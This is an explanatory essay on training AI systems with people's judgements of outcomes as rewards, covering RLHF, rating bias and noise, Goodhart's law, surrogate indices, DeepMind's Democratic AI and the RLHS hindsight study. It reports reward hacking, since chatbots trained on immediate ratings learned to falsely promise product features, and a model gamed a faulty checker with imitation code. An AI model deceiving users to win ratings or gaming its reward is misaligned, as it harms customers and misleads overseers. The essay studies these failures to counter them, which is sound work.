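# Human judgements of outcomes as a reward signal: noise, hindsight and changing values

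## What does it mean to reward a system by how people judge its results?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system does something, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards later. The rule it uses to choose what to do or say is its *policy*, and training changes that policy. In chess or Go, the rules of the game determine who won, so nobody has to judge the result. Most things people want from a machine have no such rules, so engineers often ask people to judge what the system did, or what came of it, and use those judgements as the reward. A judgement may be a star rating, a vote, a survey answer, or a customer's regret at having bought something.

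People cannot rate every attempt that training needs, so a second model usually rates attempts in their place. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a loop with two phases. In the first, people label samples of behaviour, most often by picking the better of two, and a *reward model* learns to predict their labels. The reward model can then score behaviour that nobody has looked at. In the second phase, the policy trains on the reward model's scores. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and it became famous through the large language models behind today's chatbots.

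A policy assigns a probability to each action a in each situation s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of γʰR(sₕ, aₕ) over the steps h, where R is the reward function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. RLHF keeps this objective but replaces R with the reward model's estimate of it, so what the policy learns depends on what people's labels measure.

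### A customer who rates twice

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that advises customers. One customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. After they chat, the customer buys a set and gives the chatbot five stars. Four days later the set arrives, and it is only 4K. The shop asks for another rating, and the customer gives one star.

The five stars are an *immediate rating*, which a person gives at the end of an interaction, before knowing its consequences. The one star is a *hindsight rating*, given after the person has seen the consequences or a simulation of them. The set-up comes from *RLHS*, in which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on each kind of rating, with a language model playing the customers. They found that chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers while leaving them worse off.

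The customer's "feedback" involves four different things. The first is what happened, namely that a 4K set arrived at a certain price. The second is how good that was for the customer, or the *true utility*, which depends on what the customer wanted. The same delivery would have been good for somebody who only cared about screen size. The third is what the customer thinks of the purchase. At the end of the chat they thought very well of it, although the set in the warehouse was already the wrong one. The fourth is what the customer reports, which may differ from what they think if they are polite or in a hurry.

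Liang and colleagues give true utility an exact value in their shop. A customer gets 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 gets 0.75. The researchers could calculate this because they wrote the product table and assigned the requirement themselves. A real seller knows the products but has to guess the customer's requirement. For something like a holiday or career advice, nobody has a table of the options either.

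Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function might not exist where only subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences can settle the matter, as with beauty. They treat feedback as a measurement that depends on the person's state (what they know, how tired they are), the interface and the system being trained. It seems right to think of the customer's star rating this way too, although, unlike a thermometer reading, it may have no true value to be checked against.

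### What goes into a rating

If ratings and utility share a scale, a reported judgement breaks down like this:

rating at time t = true utility under the person's values at time t + bias + noise

*Noise* is random error, such as the effect of a slip of the thumb or a bad morning, and it averages out over many ratings. *Bias* is systematic error, which remains no matter how many ratings are collected. If one star counts as −1, three stars as 0 and five stars as +1, the customer's true utility in the example was −1 and the immediate rating was +1, a gap of 2. If a thousand customers who received the same false answer gave +0.7 on average, the bias is 1.7 and the remaining 0.3 is this customer's noise.

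The hindsight rating of −1 matches the true utility, so the bias is gone in this example. But later judgements can also be biased, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was (*hindsight bias*) and to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out (*outcome bias*).

The values in the formula are indexed by time because they can change. Perhaps during those four days the customer watched a film on a friend's 4K set and stopped caring about 8K. The delivery is then decent by the customer's new values, and a second rating of four stars could be accurate. Any such change in what people value is called *drift*, whatever its cause. Drift caused by the trained system is called *influence*, for instance if the chatbot talked the customer out of wanting 8K.

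Much of the theory leaves out changes in preferences. Liang and colleagues define utility with a fixed set of preferences, which is reasonable for a television and a wait of a few days. The usual justification for reducing a person's preferences to one number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which requires those preferences to obey certain axioms of consistency. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions that a single score combines.

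The formula only separates the terms, and ratings alone are not enough to work out how large each one is. A customer whose rating falls from five stars to one may have learned a fact, changed their mind about televisions, or hit the wrong button. The shop can detect noise by asking many similar customers, but to detect bias it needs a separate measure of how well the purchase served them. To notice a change of values, it would have to ask what the customer wants now as well as how satisfied they are.

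### Why anyone wants this signal

Human judgements can go wrong in many ways, but writing the goal as a formula is also difficult. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what the formula would be for a household robot, or for a car in busy city traffic. Some systems with hand-written rewards have collected points for intermediate steps without ever reaching the goal, and others have quit a game early to avoid losing points.

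Developers now routinely use programs to check results in mathematics and coding, either by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running the code against tests. This practice is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It doesn't work for a shopping conversation, which has no answer key. Even in mathematics and coding, the checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the reference answer but written differently.

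People can often judge what they could not specify or produce. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. Most readers will prefer one, but few could state the rule behind their preference, and picking the better poem is much easier than writing one.

The reason to ask people about results in particular is that a judge who has to approve an action beforehand can only approve what they already understand. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call this "human prejudgement". If an expert scores actions by whether they look good, the system cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. A person who eats a cake, on the other hand, can report whether it was tasty without knowing anything about baking. By this standard the customer's five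 stars were also a prejudgement, because the customer gave them before tasting anything.

### Goodhart's law, and which errors a learner can use

The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, as is the more often quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with skill, so the players are less skilled than their heights would suggest. The paper also describes a worse case, in which strong optimisation leads to situations where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. In ordinary shop conversations, the happiest customers may well be the best served, but training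 can lead a chatbot into kinds of conversation that hardly occurred before, where a confident falsehood makes the customer happiest.

How far this goes depends on the kind of error. Take two answers the chatbot could give when no set in the shop has 8K, with invented numbers on the scale from −1 to +1:

| Answer | True utility | Average bias | Average immediate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of these sets has 8K" (customer buys nothing) | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
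| "Set A has 8K" (customer buys it) | −1 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

Training raises the probability of whatever earns more on average, so it moves the policy towards the false answer. The harm comes from the difference in bias between the rows. A customer who gives everybody an extra half-point shifts both rows equally and does no harm. Noise may scatter individual ratings widely around 0.2 and 0.7, and then it takes more conversations before the difference between the two averages is clear. But if the noise is random, it doesn't favour any way of talking to customers on average, so it doesn't teach the policy to prefer one.

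Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this directly, using automatic checkers so that they could plant errors and count them. They trained language models on sums with decimals. When the checker gave wrong verdicts at random, at moderate rates, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good. Then they made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. With "Certainly" as the word, progress stalled below the normal level. With "python", the model began writing imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as its supposed output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The collapse could happen even when the faulty rule had hardly ever applied at the start of training, so a low error rate measured beforehand doesn't guarantee that a rating scheme is safe to train on.

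Undeserved rewards seem to be worse than undeserved penalties. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), which studies models that reward themselves, reports that undeserved rewards did much more damage at the same total amount of error. It also reports that errors tied to the policy's own behaviour did more damage than independent ones. Egashira and colleagues found that when the checker wrongly penalised a model for one format, the model switched to another and kept learning. I would be cautious about applying these findings to human ratings.

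The example of the television customer shows why. If no set in the shop has 8K, the chatbot has only one honest answer, and a penalty for disappointing people penalizes it for being honest. Some errors in the reward do no harm, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a few even help, since scoring a mediocre output too low can keep a policy from getting stuck on it.

Noise is harmless only if it is drawn anew for each rating. A reward model learns from a finite set of ratings, and any random errors it picks up become fixed errors in its scores, which a policy can repeatedly exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of such fixed errors. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The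 gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The output with the higher gold score always won, so the comparisons contained no random error, and the smaller models' own imperfections were enough to cause the divergence. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of the same course, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, because here the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is the wrong objective.

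Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The true reward would be lower than the score but would keep rising with it. Their gold scores fell, so this kind of noise can't fully explain the result. One possible explanation is error with a heavier tail, in which huge mistakes are rare but more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the outputs with the very highest scores tend to be worse than those just below them.

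## How is a reward built from people's judgements of outcomes?

Suppose the shop wants to train its chatbot on what customers think of their purchases. Before fitting a reward model, it has to decide whom to ask, when to ask and what form the answers should take. These choices limit what the reward can measure.

### Who judges, and when

People choose whether to answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes two corrections based on sortition, which means picking people by lot. Quotas make the chosen panel match the population's demographics. The simpler correction trains only on the answers of one such panel. The other keeps everyone's answers but weights each person by their chance of being picked for a panel. Neither correction adds answers from people who didn't take the survey.

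Judges who are asked later have seen more of the outcome, but even after four days the customer can't tell whether the television will last. Instead of asking for a rating, the shop could look at behaviour, such as whether the customer returns the television. Metz and colleagues distinguish explicit feedback, which people give consciously, from implicit feedback such as facial expressions, which a system has to interpret. Behaviour is easy to record but ambiguous, because some customers will keep a disappointing television to avoid the trouble of returning it.

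### Scales, yes-or-no answers, comparisons and votes

RLHF mostly relies on comparisons between two attempts. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that each choice carries only one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the chosen attempt was, and if both were poor, a person can only call them equal. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, and it lets a person say that every attempt so far has been bad.

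Scales have their own weakness, because people's standards change. Someone who has watched a robot fall over fifty times may call its first three steps "good", then call the same three steps "poor" a week later. The method of Kharyal and colleagues allows for this by letting the rating classes change during training. For example, several grades of failure can merge into one once better attempts appear. The method also uses only the order of the classes, so it doesn't assume that the gap between one star and two is as large as the gap between four and five. At each step, it takes one attempt from every class and adjusts the reward model until the model's ranking of them matches the person's.

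A more basic problem with comparing outcomes is that people rarely live through both options. The customer bought one television and can't report how the other would have turned out. People can answer a yes-or-no question ("Are you glad you bought it?") or give a rating based only on the outcome that happened. Votes are also comparisons, but they can decide what the voters get next, which gives voters a reason to answer carefully.

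### Turning answers into a reward

To learn from comparisons, most researchers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every attempt a score R and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the exponentials are 3.32 and 1.22, and the predicted chance that a person picks A is 3.32 / 4.54, or 73%. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The training program adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty over all the comparisons, so choices that the model rated unlikely change the scores most.

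Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The scores, like the comparisons they are fitted to, therefore can't show that both options are bad. The size of the difference also depends on how consistently people choose. If everyone slightly prefers A, A wins every time and the fitted difference grows without limit, although nobody thinks A is much better. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that when the judges have different values, fitting one set of scores to all their comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule based on rankings.

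Yes-or-no reactions call for a logistic model, which has one score instead of two:

P(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−R)]

Suppose 60 of 100 customers press the thumbs-up button when the chatbot admits that no television has 8K, and 90 of 100 press it when the chatbot falsely promises one that does. The scores that fit best are ln(60/40) = 0.41 and ln(90/10) = 2.20. Here a score of zero means that half the people approve. The same formula works for emoji reactions. Neither model's calculation depends on whether people were judging the conversation or the television.

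### Training and asking again

As the policy trains against the reward model, its behaviour becomes less like the behaviour people judged. The usual remedy is to alternate between training the policy and collecting new judgements. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) describes a procedure in which the program pauses training after a set number of steps, collects comparisons of the most informative pairs (for example, those on which the reward model is least certain), refits the reward model and resumes training.

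Asking again lets people mark down behaviour that earns the policy an undeservedly high score. But when people judge outcomes, each round has to wait for the outcome. A shop that asks customers after 60 days can complete about six rounds a year, and between rounds the policy trains on a reward model that may score its latest behaviour inaccurately.

### Which action earned the judgement?

Training also has to credit a late judgement to the right action. The customer gives one star four days after a conversation of perhaps twenty messages, only one of which contained the false claim about 8K. In between, the customer has dealt with a delivery driver and watched a film on a friend's television, and either may have affected the rating.

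Standard reinforcement learning assigns credit by closeness in time. When a reward is higher or lower than expected, the action just before it gets full credit or blame, and each earlier action gets less. If the weight shrinks by 5% per step, an action 50 steps earlier gets about 8% as much as the latest one, even if it was the only action that mattered.

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, asks instead how much more likely an action looks once the result is known. (The name has nothing to do with hindsight bias in people.) The learner fits a model h(a | s, r), the probability that it had taken action a in situation s given that reward r came later. It then multiplies the reward by

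h(a | s, r) / π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action at the time. Take somebody who carries an umbrella on half of all mornings and gets home dry half the time. If 80% of the dry days were umbrella days, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for taking the umbrella and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for leaving it. With a reward of 1 for staying dry, taking the umbrella is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and leaving it is worth 0.2. The choice between tea and coffee at breakfast would be equally common on dry and wet days, so its ratio would be 1 and it would get no special credit, however close to the rain it came.

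Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) built a harsh version of this problem in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*. Only the first of many actions matters, and its effect is a reward of plus or minus 0.02 that arrives 50 steps later. Every step in between adds a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12, so the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7, about 35 times the signal. A 2023 method learned slowly because it applied the hindsight ratio only to later rewards and left each action's immediate reward unadjusted. Ramesh and colleagues applied the ratio to the immediate reward as well, which cut the variance of the learning signal from 5.99 to 0.11 in a separate one-step test.

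The improvement depends on an accurate hindsight model, which goes out of date whenever the policy changes. Ordinary methods remained preferable when informative feedback came soon after the action. The rewards were also computed rather than given by people. A person's rating adds a difficulty, because the person has already assigned some of the credit and may have blamed the chatbot for something the delivery driver did.

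Verma and Metcalf address a related gap. A person who compares two video clips of a robot judges each clip as a whole, and many ways of dividing the reward among its moments would fit that judgement. Their method gives more of the reward to moments that help predict what happens next, on the theory that people attend to those. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it reached a success rate of 80% with as little as half the feedback, although a program rather than people supplied the preferences. The theory might fail in a shop conversation, where "I'd like to buy a television" predicts most of what follows but does no harm.

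### Predicting the judgement before it arrives

Credit assignment helps once the judgement arrives, but training can't stop for two months to wait for it. One solution is to have people judge simulated outcomes. Another is to predict the late judgement from early signals, just as doctors testing a heart drug measure cholesterol instead of waiting to see who develops heart disease.

The best-known version is the *surrogate index*, which the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues published in final form in 2026. It is the expected long-term outcome Y given the early signals S and what was known about the person beforehand, X:

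index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Suppose past customers who didn't contact support in their first week rated their television 4.5 on average after two months, while those who did contact support rated it 2. The shop tries two versions of its chatbot on random groups of customers. The share who contact support in the first week is 20% with version A and 40% with version B. The index is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.0 for A and 3.5 for B, so the shop can compare the two versions after a week instead of waiting two months for ratings.

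*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this calculation. First, given X, the version each customer met must be as good as random. Second, the version must affect the outcome only through the early signals, so that once we know whether a customer contacted support, knowing which chatbot they met adds nothing to the forecast. Third, the link between signals and outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment.

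Training a policy on the index rewards it for breaking the second assumption. If the chatbot tells customers that support has a three-hour queue, fewer of them will call, and the index will rise without any change in the televisions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real-world problem, drawn from a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. If engagement on day 7 has correlated with engagement on day 60, a team may start sending notifications every seven days, which raises day-7 engagement and makes it useless for predicting day-60 engagement.

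Such forecasts have nevertheless been fairly accurate. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable after one month from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy trained directly on the first six months of revenue did not do detectably better than the status quo. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that in 95% of randomised comparisons between two versions of Netflix's service, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

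The workshop's participants agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run, but the exceptions they named included changes to the quality of content. When Facebook switched off penalties for clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. In both cases people click on things they don't much value, which is also where a shop would most want its customers' later judgement. The participants concluded that some experiments still need to run for the full period, if only to check the forecasts.

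A learner can also use a forecast without fully trusting it. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify program that aims to recommend new podcasts people will still be playing over the following 60 days. (A bandit here is a program that learns by trial which of several options works best.) The program starts with an estimate based on earlier shows and updates it with each day's listening. If the estimate of a show's long-run value from earlier shows is 10 with a variance of 4, and the estimate from its first week's listening is 14 with the same variance, the new estimate is 12 with a variance of 2. For each recommendation, the program draws a random value for each show from its current probability distribution and picks the show with the highest, so shows whose long-run value is uncertain still get some listeners.

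Zhang and colleagues proved that the losses from learning shrink as the early signals become more informative about the final reward. A large randomised test at Spotify favoured the method, and the company now uses it in production. However, its target is listening, which is a form of use, like Netflix's and Facebook's targets. The same mathematics would work if Y were the answer to "Are you glad you spent your time on this?", but showing that early signals can forecast whether people come back isn't evidence that they can forecast regret.

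### A worked example: Democratic AI

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind combined most of this construction in one experiment, reported in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). They trained a neural network to divide money among people in a way that those people would vote for.

Groups of four played an investment game over the internet. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each depending on the group. Everyone chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund. The researchers used three standard rules, which would work as follows if the rich player had 10 coins and gave 5, and the others had 2 each and gave both:

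| Rule | How it divides the fund of 17.6 coins | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of one's own coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under equal division, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so they free-ride and contributions decline. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example contributes 5 coins and gets 2.5 back. Real players in that position held back their coins, which left less for everyone.

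Each group played ten practice rounds, then ten rounds under one rule and ten under another. Its members then voted for the rule they wanted in a final, paid round of play. The chance of getting a rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

Training on live votes would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained networks on data from earlier games to imitate how people contribute, and had these simulated players play under the rule being trained. In pilot games, the best predictor of a vote was a player's payout from the fund divided by their starting coins. The researchers therefore made a simulated player's chance of voting for rule A over rule B a logistic function of the difference in this ratio, with a slope of 1.4. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that the researchers chose by hand. If a player with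 4 coins per round received 52 coins in total under A and 50 under B, the difference is 0.5 and the chance of a vote for A is 67%. For a player with 10 coins per round, the same two extra coins give a chance of only 57%. The researchers then trained the network that designed the rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the standard ones. They tested the results on new people, added their data and repeated the process.

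The final rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. New human players gave it 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarian, 60.8% against libertarian and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian. (The paper puts the number of participants at 2,508, although the votes in these three contests add up to more than that.)

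Two further contests tested why the rule succeeded. The team trained another designer in the same way, but with simulated players who learned to maximise their own return. It favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the rich one stopped contributing and the group lost out. Of 736 people, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of humans. When all players started with equal amounts, the two did about equally well. The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The network's rule beat them with 62.4% of the votes, partly because the human referees responded less to how much people had contributed.

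The simulated votes were less accurate than these victories suggest. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, preprint) reports that the simulation gave the trained rule between 51% and 52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule for every starting distribution. The trained rule's real share was 64.5% when everyone started equal and 43.5% when the poorer players had only 2 coins. So the simulated votes were accurate enough as a reward to find a good rule overall, but they predicted the wrong winner in the most unequal groups.

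The design also avoids the problem of delay. A session took 20 to 30 minutes, and people voted a few minutes after playing, with every payout already on the screen. A real tax rule affects what people save, study and build over many years. Voters would have to work out which effects came from the rule, and their values might change in the meantime. The game had no later consequences, so we can't learn from its votes whether people would still approve of a rule after living under it.

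### What followed Democratic AI

Later in 2022, members of the same team replaced the hand-made voting formula. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) had each group play two games under the same rule and vote for the one they preferred, so the games differed only by chance in how people behaved. A model learned people's preferences from those votes, the rule trained against copies of itself, and new players tried the improved rule. After seven rounds, the rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, with about a quarter as much data as the earlier work. Fresh data mattered because people behaved differently under the new rules, so models of the players predicted later groups progressively worse. Balaguer and colleagues warn that the method is only usable where it is safe to try unfinished rules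 on people.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the *Habermas Machine*, a system that drafts statements for a group with differing opinions and uses simulated votes to choose among them. A language model proposes a number of statements, for example 32, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, given what that member wrote. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes in an election. Members can then criticise the winning statement and get a revised one.

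Another successor dropped votes as the reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to maximise the total money that players took home from a shared pool over 40 rounds. The network learned to share more equally when the pool was full and to cut off people who gave nothing back, but only briefly. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that behaved similarly. In the final comparison, a retrained network earned the players more money, but they rated the simple rule as fairer and were more willing to play under it again. The simple rule also differed in two ways that the network's reward didn't measure. It divided the money more equally, and players had read an explanation of how it worked, whereas for the network they had read only a statement of its goal.

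## Are judgements made after the outcome better than judgements made before it?

The players in the Democratic AI game voted after seeing their payouts, so they had nothing left to forecast. The television customer gave five stars before knowing how well the purchase would turn out. That rating was a forecast, and most of what the customer knew about the television came from the chatbot they were rating.

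Liang and colleagues argue for hindsight ratings because a chatbot can raise an immediate rating either by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic than the facts justify. They call the second effect "positive illusion", in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and plays down bad ones. Having an outside evaluator read the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot's words shape the evaluator's forecast too. A false forecast can no longer raise the rating once the product has arrived.

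### Whose belief sets the value

Suppose the conversation ends at time k and the customer lives with the consequences for N more steps. Liang and colleagues define the customer's utility as a discounted total:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the customer does, and θ stands for the customer's preferences, which stay fixed. Let z be the customer's state of mind at the end of the conversation, including whatever the chatbot has led them to believe. EU(s, z; θ) is then the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the customer acts on z. The two values are:

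foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

In the foresight value, the expectation is over b, the customer's own belief about the world. In the hindsight value, it is over P, the belief of a *world model*, a program that simulates what happens next using its own information w. The customer's state of mind still determines what they buy in the second formula, but no longer determines how good the purchase turns out to be.

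Suppose the chatbot falsely promises 8K, leaving the customer 90% sure that the set meets the requirement at the lowest available price. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The product table lists the set as 4K, so a world model with access to the table gives a hindsight value of −1. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore favours the false promise over the honest answer, while training on hindsight does the reverse.

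The world model doesn't have to be certain. If it gives only a 70% chance that the set is 4K, the hindsight value is −0.4, still worse than buying nothing. But if it wrongly gives a 70% chance that the set is 8K, the value is +0.4 and training rewards the false promise.

### How much of the outcome the judge has to see

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about longer hindsight. A judge compares two courses of events that began from the same information, and sees each of them up to N steps after the conversation. The probability that the judge prefers the first lies between the two values of

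σ(β(ΔR ± ε)), where ε = γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

ΔR is the difference in total reward between the two options, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and β measures how consistently the judge picks the better option. The error ε covers everything that happens after the judge stops watching. As N grows, ε shrinks towards zero, and the judge's choices approach those of someone who could see the whole future.

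How fast ε shrinks as N grows depends on γ. The largest possible difference between two futures is (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), and ε is γᴺ⁺¹ times that. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, the unseen part could account for up to 59% of the maximum after four days, but only 4% after 30. If γ is 0.99, it could still account for 54% after 60 days. A shop that asks customers about a television after a few days relies on them caring mostly about those days, or on those days predicting the later ones.

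The proof assumes that rewards have upper and lower limits, that γ is below 1, and that the judge makes only random errors, which excludes the systematic mistakes people make once they know how something turned out. It also treats ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, in which the judge ignores the future, whereas in the argument about television customers the judge forecasts the future and the chatbot inflates the forecast. The theorem therefore supports long hindsight over short hindsight, but it doesn't prove that a little hindsight is better than an honest forecast. A patient who rates a dentist on the evening after an operation has some hindsight but may judge the operation less accurately than they would have that morning.

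### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones for the sake of training data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues simulate them instead, in a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). In the shop it works like this:

1. The researchers draw three products at random, each with a price and eight features, and give the customer a requirement. The chatbot sees all the features and the customer doesn't.
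2. The customer talks to the chatbot and then chooses one of the products or none.
3. The world model simulates the result, for example whether the chosen television has 8K.
4. With this result in view, the customer compares the service of two such shops and picks the better one.
5. Training on many of these choices makes the winning kinds of conversation more likely.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots in the ordinary way, where the customer compares the shops without step 3.

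A simulated result can stand in for a real one because the world model isn't given the conversation. If the simulator is a language model, leaving the conversation out of its prompt is enough. The chatbot can then affect the simulated result only through what the customer buys. If it claims that a 4K set is 8K, the simulated customer who buys the set still gets a 4K one, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to fool the simulator. The judge does read the conversation, however, so a charming chatbot might still get a better rating than its results deserve.

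Language models played every part during training. Llama-3.1-70B, a large model from Meta, acted as the customer and the world model, and smaller Llama models were the chatbots. For each kind of advice the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons to train on. They used two main algorithms. PPO trains the chatbot against a reward model in the usual way, while DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons. These were the results for one of the chatbots in the shop, with both ratings and true utility on a scale from −1 to +1:

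| Algorithm | What the judge knew | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Conversation and simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Conversation and simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is close to five stars from every customer, but on average these customers would have been better off buying nothing. PPO did more damage than DPO when the judge knew only the conversation, which fits the idea that a policy trained harder against a faulty measure ends up further from the goal.

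Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations (where a customer might need a gluten-free menu) and with advice on online courses. Ordinary training again raised immediate ratings and lowered true utility, while hindsight training raised true utility. Some of the effect carried over to unrelated tasks. On a test of whether a model can recognise invented answers to questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before either kind of training, 50% after ordinary training in the shop and 58% after hindsight training there.

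Liang and colleagues have made their explanation more specific since the first version. In a 2024 workshop abstract, they credited the improvement to "simply delaying human feedback". In later versions, they credit it to separating the rating from a forecast that the chatbot can influence. They keep this explanation and the same claims about results in the abstract published in Findings of the ACL in July 2026.

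### The study with 200 people

Two hundred people then tried two of the trained chatbots. Each person got one chatbot and one of ten shopping scenarios, with a requirement such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price, and received answers that the chatbot had generated beforehand. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

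| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share returning the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The differences in the last three rows are far too large to be chance, but the difference in the first row could easily be. With about 100 people per chatbot, and ratings that varied by about one star from person to person, two equally popular chatbots would usually differ by more than 0.05. The simulated customers gave higher ratings to the chatbot that misled them, but this study shows only that real people didn't give it lower ones. If immediate ratings are no lower for the misleading chatbot, training on them won't favour the honest one.

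Liang and colleagues found that people who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility, but they found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. This suggests that a shop could check its immediate ratings against outcomes, find that they agree well, and then lose that agreement by training on them.

The purchases were hypothetical, so participants never spent their own money, waited for a delivery or owned the television. The whole session took about five minutes, and the "hindsight" was an on-screen message about one fact. The study therefore tests what happens when people receive information they lacked. It leaves out most other effects of the passage of time, such as fading memories of the conversation, changing tastes in televisions and annoyance at an unrelated problem with the delivery.

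### What buyers and simulators don't know

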